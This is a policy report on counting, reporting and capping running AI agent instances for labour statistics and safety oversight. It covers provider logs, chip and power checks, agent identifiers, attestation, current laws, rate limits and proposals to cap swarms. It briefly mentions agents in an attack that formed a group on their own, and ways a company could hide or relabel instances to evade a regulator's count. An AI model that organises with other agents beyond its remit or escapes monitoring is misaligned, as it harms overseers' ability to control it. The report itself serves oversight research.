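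Researchers disagree about whether AI labour is getting more expensive relative to human labour. The philosopher Toby Ord sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost of AI agents is rising quickly. But Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a run can cost more simply because the model is doing a longer task, for which a person would also charge more. METR's data on earlier models support this explanation. Successful runs near the limit of a model's ability cost about 3% of what a person would have been paid, and that share did not rise from one model to the next.

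METR has also measured an *expenditure horizon*, the budget above which people achieve more for the money than an AI does. The task was to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. AI agents working alone could spend up to $10,000 per run, but the best stopped being good value at about $3,300, and some made no real progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, but the result still shows why the cost of an hour-long task is a poor guide to the cost of a large project, because an agent that runs out of good ideas can keep spending money.

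### From AI workers to lost jobs

Seven million human-equivalent workers could not take 7 million jobs, because the estimate covers only tasks that the models can already do. If AI can do 40% of the work of ten people, an employer might manage with six, but only by combining the remaining work into six full jobs. A clinic with one receptionist per shift would still need that person for the whole shift, even if AI did 40% of the work.

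People also have to check the work. Suppose an AI does an hour-long task for $6.50, an engineer who costs $75 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing the result, and a quarter of results are so bad that the engineer has to redo the task.

- AI: $6.50
- Review: 15 minutes, or $18.75
- Repeating failed tasks: 15 minutes on average, or $18.75
- Total: $44 and half an hour of human time

The company saves 41% of the cost and half of the engineer's time. At that rate, 7 million AI workers would save the time of 3.5 million people. If the AI cost $65, at the top of the range, the total would be $102.50, and it would be cheaper to leave the task to the engineer.

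Lower costs can also increase demand, because customers buy more software when its price falls. If each piece of software takes half as much human time, employment stays the same when sales double. If production costs and prices both fall by 41%, sales double at a price elasticity of about 1.3, meaning that each 1% cut in price raises sales by about 1.3%. With the same number of AI workers, employment would instead fall by about 35% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by about 45% at an elasticity of 2.

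Finally, the 7 million figure represents capacity that is already in use. It stands for tokens that OpenAI's models were already producing, about four-fifths of them for ChatGPT users. Many of those users were asking questions that nobody would have hired a person to answer. To replace employees on a large scale, OpenAI would have to take chips away from these users or buy more.

Even if AI could do every office job, the world's chips could replace only a limited number of workers. Caseymilkweed started with 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. At half an hour of H100 time per hour of human work, these could do 8 million hours of work every hour. That matches 8 million people working around the clock, less than 1% of knowledge workers, or 24 million working eight-hour days. With the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026, the same method gives 90 million workers, or about 9%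 of knowledge workers. That would be enough to transform several large occupations, but not to replace office workers in general.

### How quickly organisations change

Even with enough chips, employers have to reorganise work before they can use AI labour well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

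Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A thousand times as many AI chemists would mostly lengthen the queue for trials. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to look for ways to make trials faster without making them less safe.

They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Much office work is closer to writing a paper than to solving a problem with a known answer, so benchmark scores may overstate how much of it AI can take over.

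This view explains why agent capacity can grow 4.6-fold in a year while employment hardly changes. It is less convincing for work that customers buy one piece at a time. Someone who needs a letter translated can switch from a freelancer to an AI today, without reorganising anything. Employers can also respond long before they redesign any jobs, by not replacing people who leave. If they are doing so, the first sign of AI's effect on the labour market would be a fall in hiring.

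### What the employment data show

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, describes roughly that pattern. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the number of white-collar jobs in the US at about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The researchers attribute the gap of 1.5 million to people employers never hired, not to layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

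In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Young graduates have the most to lose from this decline. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that about 73% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, managerial or office jobs, compared with 29% of people the same age without a degree.

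The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. White-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4. AI agents could do very little paid work then, so AI can't have caused much of the early decline, though it may explain more of the recent part. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that growth would have continued at its pre-pandemic rate.

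Stronger evidence that AI plays a part comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. The comparison controls for company-wide shocks, so a general downturn at technology firms can't easily explain the fall. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work itself rather than help a person do it. Pay changed much less than employment.

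Other studies have found little or no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any occupation. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1%. A 2025 study by the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings found no clear disruption of the US labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods of technological change, but the change had begun before ChatGPT.

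These findings are compatible. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, a 16% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 0.3%, too little to stand out in national figures. The Danish study also used surveys from 2023 and 2024, when people were using chatbots but few companies had agents. It is good evidence that chatbots alone had little effect on wages, but it doesn't show what agents are doing in late 2026. On this evidence, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, while its effect on total employment is still small or hidden by other changes.

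None of these studies measures AI use by the number of instances. Brynjolfsson and colleagues classify occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, the Burning Glass report compares industries by how widely they use it, and the Danish surveys asked workers whether they used a chatbot. An office where one person asks a chatbot for synonyms can therefore count the same as one that runs a thousand agents.

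### The instance count as a labour statistic

Better data on AI use would help, since existing labour statistics don't cover it well. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) describes what the US government already collects. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* identifies gaps in the data on jobs that new technologies create. A statistical agency could ask companies how many instances they run, but the answers would be hard to interpret.

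Suppose a company has 60,000 agent sessions running at any moment. If a new model works twice as fast, the instance count falls to 30,000 although the company is automating just as much work. The count could also double because developers leave more sessions open overnight. A session that does a day's skilled work would count the same as one that renames a few files.

Tokens are easier to count, but a wordy model uses more of them for the same work. At Intercom, about 60% of token spending went on agents checking whether anything had happened, so a token total would have greatly overstated the useful work.

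Spending has the practical advantage that companies already record it and can compare it with their wage bills. An agency would need to correct for prices, which change quickly. When Fable 5.1 made rereading 75% cheaper, a customer with paddo's pattern of use would have paid about half as much for the same work. Spending also leaves out developers' unbilled use of their own AI, which may include some of the heaviest use.

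Counts of completed tasks come closest to what labour economists want to know, especially if each task is recorded with an estimate of how long a person would have taken and which occupation would have done it. These estimates are hard to get right because companies have an incentive to exaggerate how much their AI achieves, and nobody can say how long a person would have spent on work that no one would have paid a person to do. An agency could have independent experts grade a sample of tasks, much as price statisticians check a sample of goods.

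For most purposes, spending is the best measure available now, though a sample of completed tasks would be better. The instance count is more useful in jobs where a person, like an instance, handles one case at a time. If a call centre's AI is holding 400 conversations at once, it is doing the work of about 400 people, assuming its calls last as long as theirs would.

The most informative study would link AI use to payrolls company by company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'It's not going away'* that Brynjolfsson is already working with ADP's Nela Richardson on a live dashboard of AI's effects on entry-level jobs. If some of the employers in ADP's records also shared their AI bills, researchers could test whether the companies that spend the most on AI are the ones that have stopped hiring.

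## How instances can be counted and reported

A government that wanted an instance count, for labour statistics or for safety, would have to get it from companies. Companies already keep most of the records needed, but no single company holds all of them, and outsiders can check them only roughly. None of the main AI laws requires a developer to report how many instances it is running.

### Who can count what

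Running one agent may involve up to four kinds of company. An agent that checks contracts for a law firm might run on a start-up's software and call Claude through Amazon's cloud, which might use chips in another firm's data centre. Each company sees a different part of the work.

| Company | What it sees | What it can count |
|---|---|---|
| Chip operator | Chips, their power use and how busy they are | An upper limit on sequences |
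| Cloud provider | Which customers rent which machines, and when | Machines per customer; replicas, if it also runs the serving software |
| Model provider | Each request's time, account, model and tokens | Replicas and sequences; sessions only by inference |
| Agent operator | When each task starts, waits, launches sub-agents and ends | Its own sessions and sub-agents |

The model provider has the best view of sequences, because its software puts them into batches. Only the agent operator can be sure when a task began and ended, and it knows nothing about other operators' tasks.

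A developer that runs its own agents on its own model and chips can produce every count in the table, so instances should be easiest to count when they are deployed internally. But *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, acknowledges a significant gap in public information about how developers use their own systems.

### Finding the peak

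An agent operator can find its peak number of simultaneous instances from their start and end times alone. It sorts all the starts and ends into one list by time, then goes down the list, adding one at each start and subtracting one at each end. The highest running total is the peak.

Suppose an operator runs five sessions in a morning: A from 9:00 to 9:40, B from 9:10 to 9:25, C from 9:20 to 10:00, D from 9:25 to 9:35 and E from 9:50 to 10:10.

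| Time | Event | Sessions running |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A starts | 1 |
| 9:10 | B starts | 2 |
| 9:20 | C starts | 3 |
| 9:25 | B ends | 2 |
| 9:25 | D starts | 3 |
| 9:35 | D ends | 2 |
| 9:40 | A ends | 1 |
| 9:50 | E starts | 2 |
| 10:00 | C ends | 1 |
| 10:10 | E ends | 0 |

The peak is 3. The sessions last 125 minutes in total, so the average over the 70 minutes is 125 ÷ 70, or about 1.8. An operator that counted every session open at some point between nine and ten o'clock would report 5.

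B ends in the same minute that D starts. If the operator processed the start first, the total would briefly reach 4, although no four sessions overlapped. Such ties are common when software rounds times to the minute, so a reporting rule should require operators to process ends before starts.

Missing records cause more trouble than ties. A session that crashes may leave no end time, which makes the total permanently one too high. The service in the first section's worked example starts 2.88 million sessions a day. If one in 1,000 left no end time, the count would gain 2,880 sessions a day that were no longer running. After three weeks, these would outnumber the 60,000 real sessions. Operators usually fix this by having each session send a regular signal that it is still running, and closing any session whose signals stop.

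The computation is trivial. That service would generate 5.76 million events a day, which a laptop can sort in seconds. A model provider can apply the same method to the start and end of each request to count the sequences being processed at once.

### What model providers already record

The most detailed survey of providers' records is *Beyond Training*, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari (2026). It assesses twenty ways to govern AI models in use: six for monitoring them, seven for verifying what the monitoring shows and seven for enforcing rules. Its evidence is mainly what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had documented by May 2026. Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that a major provider already has in production.

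All four companies record the tokens that each request uses, because they bill for them. Anthropic gives separate figures for input, output, thinking, and text that the model writes to or reads from its cache. All four also link each request to an account and can trace it afterwards. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for some of the most capable models.

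Records of location are less complete. Amazon documents quotas and logs for each region, and Anthropic lets customers choose between processing in the US and anywhere in the world. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose a region for a project, but its standard platform has no monitoring across regions. These records cover where a provider accepted and routed a request, but they don't prove which chips processed it.

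None of Ansari's twenty mechanisms is a count of running instances, but providers could easily count sequences, since their systems track when each request arrives and finishes. Providers also enforce limits on requests per minute, so they must already keep running totals for each account. Ansari expects that a regulator could soon get usage records for every request by requiring them.

### Why the records depend on an honest company

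A mechanism in daily use can still fail against someone who wants to defeat it, so Ansari also rates each one against twelve opponents, combining four roles with three levels of resources. The roles that matter most for counting are the user and the deployer (the company that runs the model).

| Opponent | Adequate mechanisms, low resources | Medium resources | High resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 | 6 | 3 |
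| Deployer | 9 of 20 | 2 | 0 |

The provider makes the records of its customers' requests, so customers can't easily falsify them. But a dishonest provider can leave sessions out of its logs or run the model on machines that keep no logs. Token records are not adequate against any deployer, whatever its resources, and account records are adequate only against deployers at the lowest level of resources.

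The worst case is a state that runs a model in its own data centres. Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms as inadequate in this case and three as partly effective: attested inference, signed tool calls and rate limits.

The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater redid seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The basic pattern hardly depends on the exact ratings, because any record is least reliable as a check on whoever writes it. A regulator can therefore trust what a provider reports about its customers more than what it reports about its own agents.

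### How honest counts go wrong

Even honest companies will struggle to count sessions that customers run on their own machines, because the customer's software runs the agent's loop and sends the provider one request at a time, often without identifying the session. Accounts don't solve this problem because, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems*, an account only separates one user's activity from another's, and the tokens software uses to identify itself to a service usually belong to a user or a device.

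Each request in a session normally repeats the text of the one before. A provider can therefore make a good guess at which requests belong to the same session by checking whether a new request begins with the whole of an earlier one. This method fails when an agent replaces its context with a summary, or when one session splits into several that share an opening. Asking customers to label their sessions would be more reliable, as long as they had no reason to mislabel them.

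Counts also go wrong when a company splits its work between clouds. Suppose A and B in the example ran on one cloud and C, D and E on another. Each cloud would report a peak of 2, for a total of 4, but the true peak was 3 because the two clouds peaked at different times. Averages can be added (0.8 and 1.0 make 1.8), so a regulator should collect averages, or minute-by-minute totals that it can combine before looking for the peak.

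Adding up companies' counts overstates the total if two companies report the same session. For example, Amazon and Anthropic might both count a session that used Claude through Amazon's cloud. In the busiest hour that Arya and colleagues measured, adding up the counts for each deployment would have overstated the number of Deep Research sessions almost fourfold.

Only the owner of a private machine can count the instances of an open-weight model running on it. Networks such as Petals divide a single request among many people's computers, so no one machine runs a complete instance. Uncounted instances matter less on home computers, which can run only a few each, than on a private cluster with thousands of chips. For those clusters, Ansari suggests falling back on controls over the chips.

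Privacy rules limit what records providers can keep and for how long. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws would permit it in enough detail. Counting instances, however, requires only a start time, an end time and a random label for each, with none of the text.

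A provider could keep a live counter and save one total a minute, or 1,440 numbers a day, without recording any single session. But then nobody could check the totals afterwards. Deleting logs after 30 days causes the same problem, because most of a quarter's logs would be gone by the time an auditor received the quarterly report. Keeping each session's times and random label for a year, without the text, seems a reasonable compromise.

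### What chips and power can show

An outsider who doesn't trust a company's logs can look at its hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is unusually easy to govern because it is easy to measure and large deployments need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The paper discusses an international registry of AI chips, reports from cloud providers and ways to monitor workloads without exposing customers' data. The reports it describes cover training, but a regulator could ask for the same information about inference.

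Hardware limits how many instances can run at once. By NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, a data centre with 100 megawatts of chip power could run about 6.1 million busy agents on the benchmark's open model. If a company claimed to run 20 million there at the same speed, its claim would exceed the limit. But if it reported 60,000, the limit couldn't be used to check that number, because the other chips might be training the next model. An upper limit therefore doesn't help a government detect hidden instances, since it only exposes reports that are too high.

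Chips don't strictly limit the number of open sessions either, because many open sessions are waiting for a person. If sessions wait as much as they did in Zhu and colleagues' data, the same chips could support about thirty open sessions for every busy one.

Combining meter readings with token records would give a better check. The regulator would estimate how much power the reported tokens needed and subtract it from what the data centre used. If reported inference accounts for 45 of the 100 megawatts and documented research for another 50, the remaining 5 megawatts could run about 300,000 agents, five times the 60,000 in the company's report. Estimates of power use would have to be very accurate to rule out that many hidden agents. They aren't accurate enough yet, since none of the providers Ansari examined reports the energy used per request.

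### Giving each instance an identifier

Counting would be easier if every instance carried a label. Chan and colleagues propose labelling each instance with a unique string and information such as who runs it, its past incidents and which other instances it started. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which links a particular plane to its maintenance history.

The links between instances would be especially useful for counting. A regulator could use them to separate lead sessions from their sub-agents, or to trace messages from a thousand accounts back to one original instruction. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that governments could use summary statistics from such identifiers to learn how widely agents operate in high-risk settings.

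Counting the identifiers would give the number of instances started, not the number running. The count also depends on how an instance is defined. Chan and colleagues tie an instance to a context window and its first user, and treat a regenerated reply in a chat as a new instance, so a user who regenerated an answer five times would create five more instances.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent identifiers to the process numbers an operating system uses to track running programs. An operating system can rely on its numbers because it starts every program itself, but no company starts every agent on the internet. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) therefore distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere online. A regulator would need global identifiers to notice that two cloud providers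 had reported the same session, but these would also make it easier to track people's agents across services.

Identifiers can also be forged. An attacker might alter one on its way to the recipient, invent one, or attach a genuine one to a different instance. Chan and colleagues think encrypted connections and digital signatures can deal with the first two, and that existing standards for binding a label to a piece of content could help with the third. The third is the most serious for a count, because a thousand sessions with the same identifier would look like one. Some of the agents on OpenAI's message board adopted signatures after one accidentally impersonated another.

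Pressure to adopt identifiers would come mostly from the services that agents use. A bank, for example, could slow down requests from agents that don't present one. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, in areas such as financial transactions, and would still let instances without identifiers use services. This pressure would hardly affect agents doing research inside an AI company, since they may never use an outside service.

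### Proving which model ran

Cryptography could let a regulator check some claims without trusting the company. The most practical version is attested inference, in which the model runs inside a sealed-off part of the hardware that issues a signed statement of what code it is running. Google sells this kind of protection for general computing, and Nvidia supports it on its H100 and B200 chips. None of the four providers offers it through its model service. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology, and estimates that introducing it would take two to three years. The survey gives no price for it.

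A zero-knowledge proof would be stronger because it shows mathematically that a particular model produced an output from a particular input, without revealing the input or the model's weights. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models. For the largest models, Ansari reports that the extra time and computation are orders of magnitude beyond what would be commercially viable, and estimates that practical use is five to ten years away.

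A regulator might need proofs for only a random sample of outputs, chosen after the provider has committed to its records. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the output. Proving one output in 100,000 would then add 1% to the provider's computation. If the provider had secretly used a different model for 1% of outputs, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

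Signing, a related method that needs fewer resources, is already in use. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning and Google signs both reasoning and tool calls, so that each can later check that its own model produced them. Ansari rates signing as the most robust of the twenty mechanisms, but outsiders can't yet use the signatures to verify anything.

All of these techniques can prove that a particular output came from a particular model, but not that the developer has disclosed every output. A developer could provide valid proofs for a million sessions and leave out another million. To confirm a total, a regulator would need a complete list of the developer's chips and a signed total from each one, which would mean combining attestation with something like the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

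### What developers must report now

The main reporting duties in the EU, California and New York do not include a count of instances. Ansari finds that the legal thresholds based on computing power apply to training and do not address inference. The closest requirements are to report on users or on risks from internal use.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Its Annex XIII lists the criteria the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a model belongs in that category. One criterion is the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Another is the number of registered end-users. The Act does not require every developer to report these figures regularly.

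The annex also mentions a model's "level of autonomy and scalability", a phrase repeated in the European Commission's *Recital 111*. Scalability could plausibly include how many copies of a model can run, but the annex gives no unit for it and lists it under evaluations of capability. In its guidance on agents, the Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it counts as a systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that the number of instances is relevant in a particular case, but the annex doesn't mention it.

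Even user numbers are hard to define. In a study for the Commission's research centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose that large providers report each month how many people used each model. They reject public substitutes such as downloads and web searches because these don't track use closely enough, and surveys because most people don't know which model they are using. They leave open whether the Act would allow such a requirement.

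Röttger and colleagues also found that one customer of a model provider may run an app with many users of its own, so a count of customers can fall far short of the number of people and would miss even more of the agents. The researchers were mainly concerned with a model's biases influencing the people who talk to it, so counting people made sense for them. They rejected counting requests because one user may make many, but those are the users a regulator interested in agents would want to know about.

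The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the AI Act. Signatories report a model's systemic risks and their mitigation to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. They also keep standard documentation, which includes the model's computing and energy use, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Neither summary mentions a count of instances. Röttger and colleagues note that the code's third draft listed numbers of business users and end-users among possible sources of risk, but put little emphasis on them.

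California's SB 53 comes closer to covering the instances that outsiders know least about, which are those that developers run internally. Most duties in the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, such a developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of these models. It must also explain how it reviews these assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".

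The law doesn't define "extensively", and the number of instances would be one obvious way to define it. But a developer can comply without reporting any number. The public report that accompanies a new model covers details like its release date, languages and intended uses. The state's form for a critical safety incident has only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could describe 1,200 agents on this form as "a model", as early accounts of the Hugging Face attack did.

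New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the Act's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, and the incident reports have the same four items. Large developers must also file disclosure statements and renew them every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Two years is a long interval for tracking the number of instances, which can double in a few months.

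New York may still be the most likely place to require a count. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office might be able to require instance counts without a new law, depending on how it and the courts interpret the act.

### What a useful report would contain

A single number would be nearly useless to a regulator, because it would not distinguish chatbots answering customers from unreleased models doing AI research. The table shows what a developer might report if it ran all the sessions in the first section's example for its own research. The token figure assumes that each of the 24,000 sequences in process produces 35 tokens a second.

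| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased, with a version number |
| Purpose | Internal AI research |
| Average sessions running | 60,000 |
| Peak sessions running | 120,000 |
| Sessions started | 2.88 million a day |
| Counting rules | Includes sub-agents; drops a session after it has waited an hour for a person |
| Output tokens | 73 billion a day |
| Monitoring coverage | 99.2% of sessions |

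Several of these items can be checked against one another. By Little's law, 2.88 million sessions a day can average 60,000 at once only if they last about 30 minutes each. Dividing tokens by sessions gives about 25,000 tokens per session, which an inspector could compare with a few real sessions. The coverage figure implies that an average of 480 sessions are running unmonitored at any moment, which gives a regulator something to act on.

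The same checks make the report harder to manipulate. A company that wanted a smaller number could relabel every ten sessions as one session with ten threads. Its reported average would fall to 6,000, but its tokens per session would jump to 250,000, and the regulator could ask why. A real change in how the agents work might have the same effect, so the jump would justify checking the logs but wouldn't prove cheating. Companies will have little incentive to manipulate the number as long as it has no consequences for them.

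### Secrecy and outside evaluators

Developers have good reasons not to publish these figures. Competitors would learn how far a company had automated its own work from its instance count for internal research, and could guess at its spare capacity from the peak count. Sastry and colleagues list the leakage of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the main risks of governing computing power.

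According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, an amendment removed the risk assessments for internal use from public disclosure, so the state receives confidential summaries instead. The law restricts access to officials who need the information and exempts the summaries from public-records requests. The summaries could also include instance counts. If officials wanted to publish something, they could use broad bands such as 10,000 to 100,000 instances. Publishing industry totals would be riskier, because if only two companies contributed, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

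Under those confidentiality terms, a report on internal use seems worth the effort, because only a few companies would have to produce it and their systems already generate the data. The case for counting customers' sessions is weaker, because providers would have to guess which requests belong together, the privacy problems are greater, and token totals by type of customer would give regulators much of the same information.

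Governments could also leave the counting to evaluators who already work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

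People with inside access can find numbers that would not appear on a reporting form. Wijk and colleagues' visits to OpenAI, for example, produced the first public count of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators can also see whether a company is calling its sub-agents "tools", or whether a cluster is missing from its logs.

But evaluators depend on what the company lets them see, as Wijk and colleagues did. The current arrangements are also voluntary. If evaluators counted differently at different companies, their figures would not be comparable.

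The two approaches would work better together. The law would set the definitions and timetable, and the developer would produce the count. An evaluator would then pick a few days at random, recompute the peak and average from the raw start and end times, and check the list of machines against the company's chip purchases. Stix and colleagues propose something similar for other information about internal systems, which developers would share with selected staff and government agencies instead of the public.

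## Limits on the number of instances

AI companies already limit how much AI their customers can run, but most of these limits apply to requests, tokens or spending, and hardly any apply to the number of instances. Companies set them to share out scarce chips, prevent fraud and protect customers from surprise bills. Some people now want limits for safety reasons, but few of them have proposed a number, and any cap would also need a rule for what happens to the instances above it.

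### How a rate limit works

A rate limit is a maximum amount of use in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the maximum number of requests, input tokens and output tokens a customer is allowed per minute for each model, and a monthly spending cap for each level of service. The table shows the figures for Claude Fable 5.2. The last two columns are based on an output of 35 tokens a second per sequence and a price of $40 per million output tokens, and they exclude the cost of input.

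| Level | Requests per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap | Sequences at once | Time to reach the spending cap at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 100,000 | $500 | 48 | 2.1 hours |
| Build | 10,000 | 300,000 | $1,000 | 143 | 1.4 hours |
| Scale | 13,000 | 800,000 | $200,000 | 381 | 4.3 days |

Anthropic enforces the rate limits with a method called a token bucket, in which the "tokens" are permits, not pieces of text. The bucket holds at most *B* permits and refills at a steady *r* permits per second. Each request uses some up. When too few remain, the server rejects the request and the customer's software has to try again later. In any period of *t* seconds, a customer can therefore use at most

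*B + r × t*

permits. A large bucket allows bursts, while a small one spreads use out evenly. Anthropic warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may work in practice as one request a second.

Such a limit never mentions instances, but it restricts how many can run at once:

*sequences at once ≤ output tokens allowed per second ÷ tokens per second for each sequence*

At the Start level, the limit of 100,000 tokens a minute is 1,667 a second, enough for 48 sequences at once. The limit of 4,000 requests a minute sets a second maximum. If a request takes 30 seconds on average, Little's law gives at most 2,000 requests in process at once. The token limit is the tighter of the two unless the average answer is shorter than 25 tokens.

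The number of open sessions can be much higher. If sessions spend 40% of their time on model calls, as in the first section's worked example, about 120 could be open under the same limit. If they spend 3.3%, as in Zhu and colleagues' data, about 1,400 could be open, most of them waiting for somebody to type.

Anthropic's 1,000-agent Fermat team wrote about 1.2 million tokens a minute, which would have exceeded the limit at every level in the table. A customer who wanted to repeat the run would have to negotiate a higher limit, as the largest customers do.

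All four providers that Ansari surveyed publish limits like these. Ansari points out that a provider can change how much AI a customer can run by changing a quota, without new equipment, which makes quotas a ready-made tool for a regulator. But Amazon sets its quotas separately for each region and model, so a customer that reaches one quota may still have capacity under others.

### Caps inside agent products

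Coding agents limit the number of instances directly. In an automated workflow, Anthropic's Claude Code runs up to 16 sub-agents at once by default, to protect the user's computer, and up to 1,000 in total, to stop runaway loops. Users can change the limit on simultaneous sub-agents to anything from 1 to 256. The program also warns users when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or seems likely to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but it doesn't stop the run.

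By default, OpenAI's Codex allows six open agent threads and a nesting depth of one, so a sub-agent can't start its own sub-agents. The depth limit matters because each level of delegation can multiply the number of agents. If every agent could start five others, one level would add 5 agents and three levels would add 155. The cap of six would still limit how many were open at once, but the rest could start as threads closed, and the user would pay for all of them. Codex therefore also lets users set a token budget for the whole group. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 50,000 tokens. Once the agents have used it, the lead agent has to work with whatever they have finished.

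At the other extreme, Cloudflare's *Limits* allows one account to run tens of millions of agents at once. These are small programs that keep track of a task and may spend most of their time waiting for output from a language model running elsewhere. A legal cap that used Cloudflare's definition of an agent would be either meaningless or far too strict.

Many companies can't enforce even a budget on their AI agents. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey of 107 enterprises by VentureBeat, a technology news site. In the survey, 21% relied entirely on logs they read afterwards, so they couldn't stop runaway spending in real time. Another 30% used budget caps or throttling built into their platforms, and 25% had built their own gateways to intercept agents. About a quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models, which lowers the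 bill but doesn't stop an agent, so the share without a real-time stop may be well above 21%. Sampling error alone could move the 21% figure by about 8 percentage points either way. Among companies with at least 10,000 employees, 18% relied entirely on logs, compared with 23% of smaller ones, so size made little difference.

### Proposals to limit agents for safety

Davenport wants to outlaw large swarms but doesn't define "large" or say who would enforce the ban. Davenport argues for the ban on the grounds that people will have to monitor the agents. A Google DeepMind paper Davenport cites predicts that agents will monitor one another, but how they would do so is still unsolved.

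A ban on swarms would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, one of Davenport's main examples, because OpenAI had launched separate tests and the agents formed a group by themselves. To prevent agents from doing this, a law would have to cover unrelated agents that share a network or a file store, which would include most agents in any data centre.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more detailed scheme called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Every agent would have an entry in a register that ties it to a legally responsible person or company. Before an agent could create a copy or a sub-agent, software would check a policy that the responsible party had written in advance. The policy would state whether the agent may replicate and for what purpose, how many copies it may make, how many levels deep the copying may go, and where the copies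 may run. Each copy would need its own entry in the register from its first action.

The scheme also sets ceilings for a group as a whole. If 100 agents may each spend $1,000, together they could spend $100,000 without any of them breaking a rule, unless the group has its own ceiling.

Another of its limits concerns escalations, the decisions that agents refer to a person. A growing group may refer more decisions than the person can handle. If escalations exceeded a set rate, the software would restrict what the group may do or suspend replication until the person had caught up. An agent couldn't approve a request from a copy it had created.

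Blycha and colleagues let each company decide how many copies to run, so their scheme could enforce a cap but doesn't set one. It would rely largely on banks, airlines and other businesses refusing to deal with unregistered agents, which wouldn't affect an agent doing research inside an AI company. Blycha and colleagues concede that it wouldn't stop anyone from copying an open model onto hardware outside the system. They plan to run simulations but haven't tested the scheme yet.

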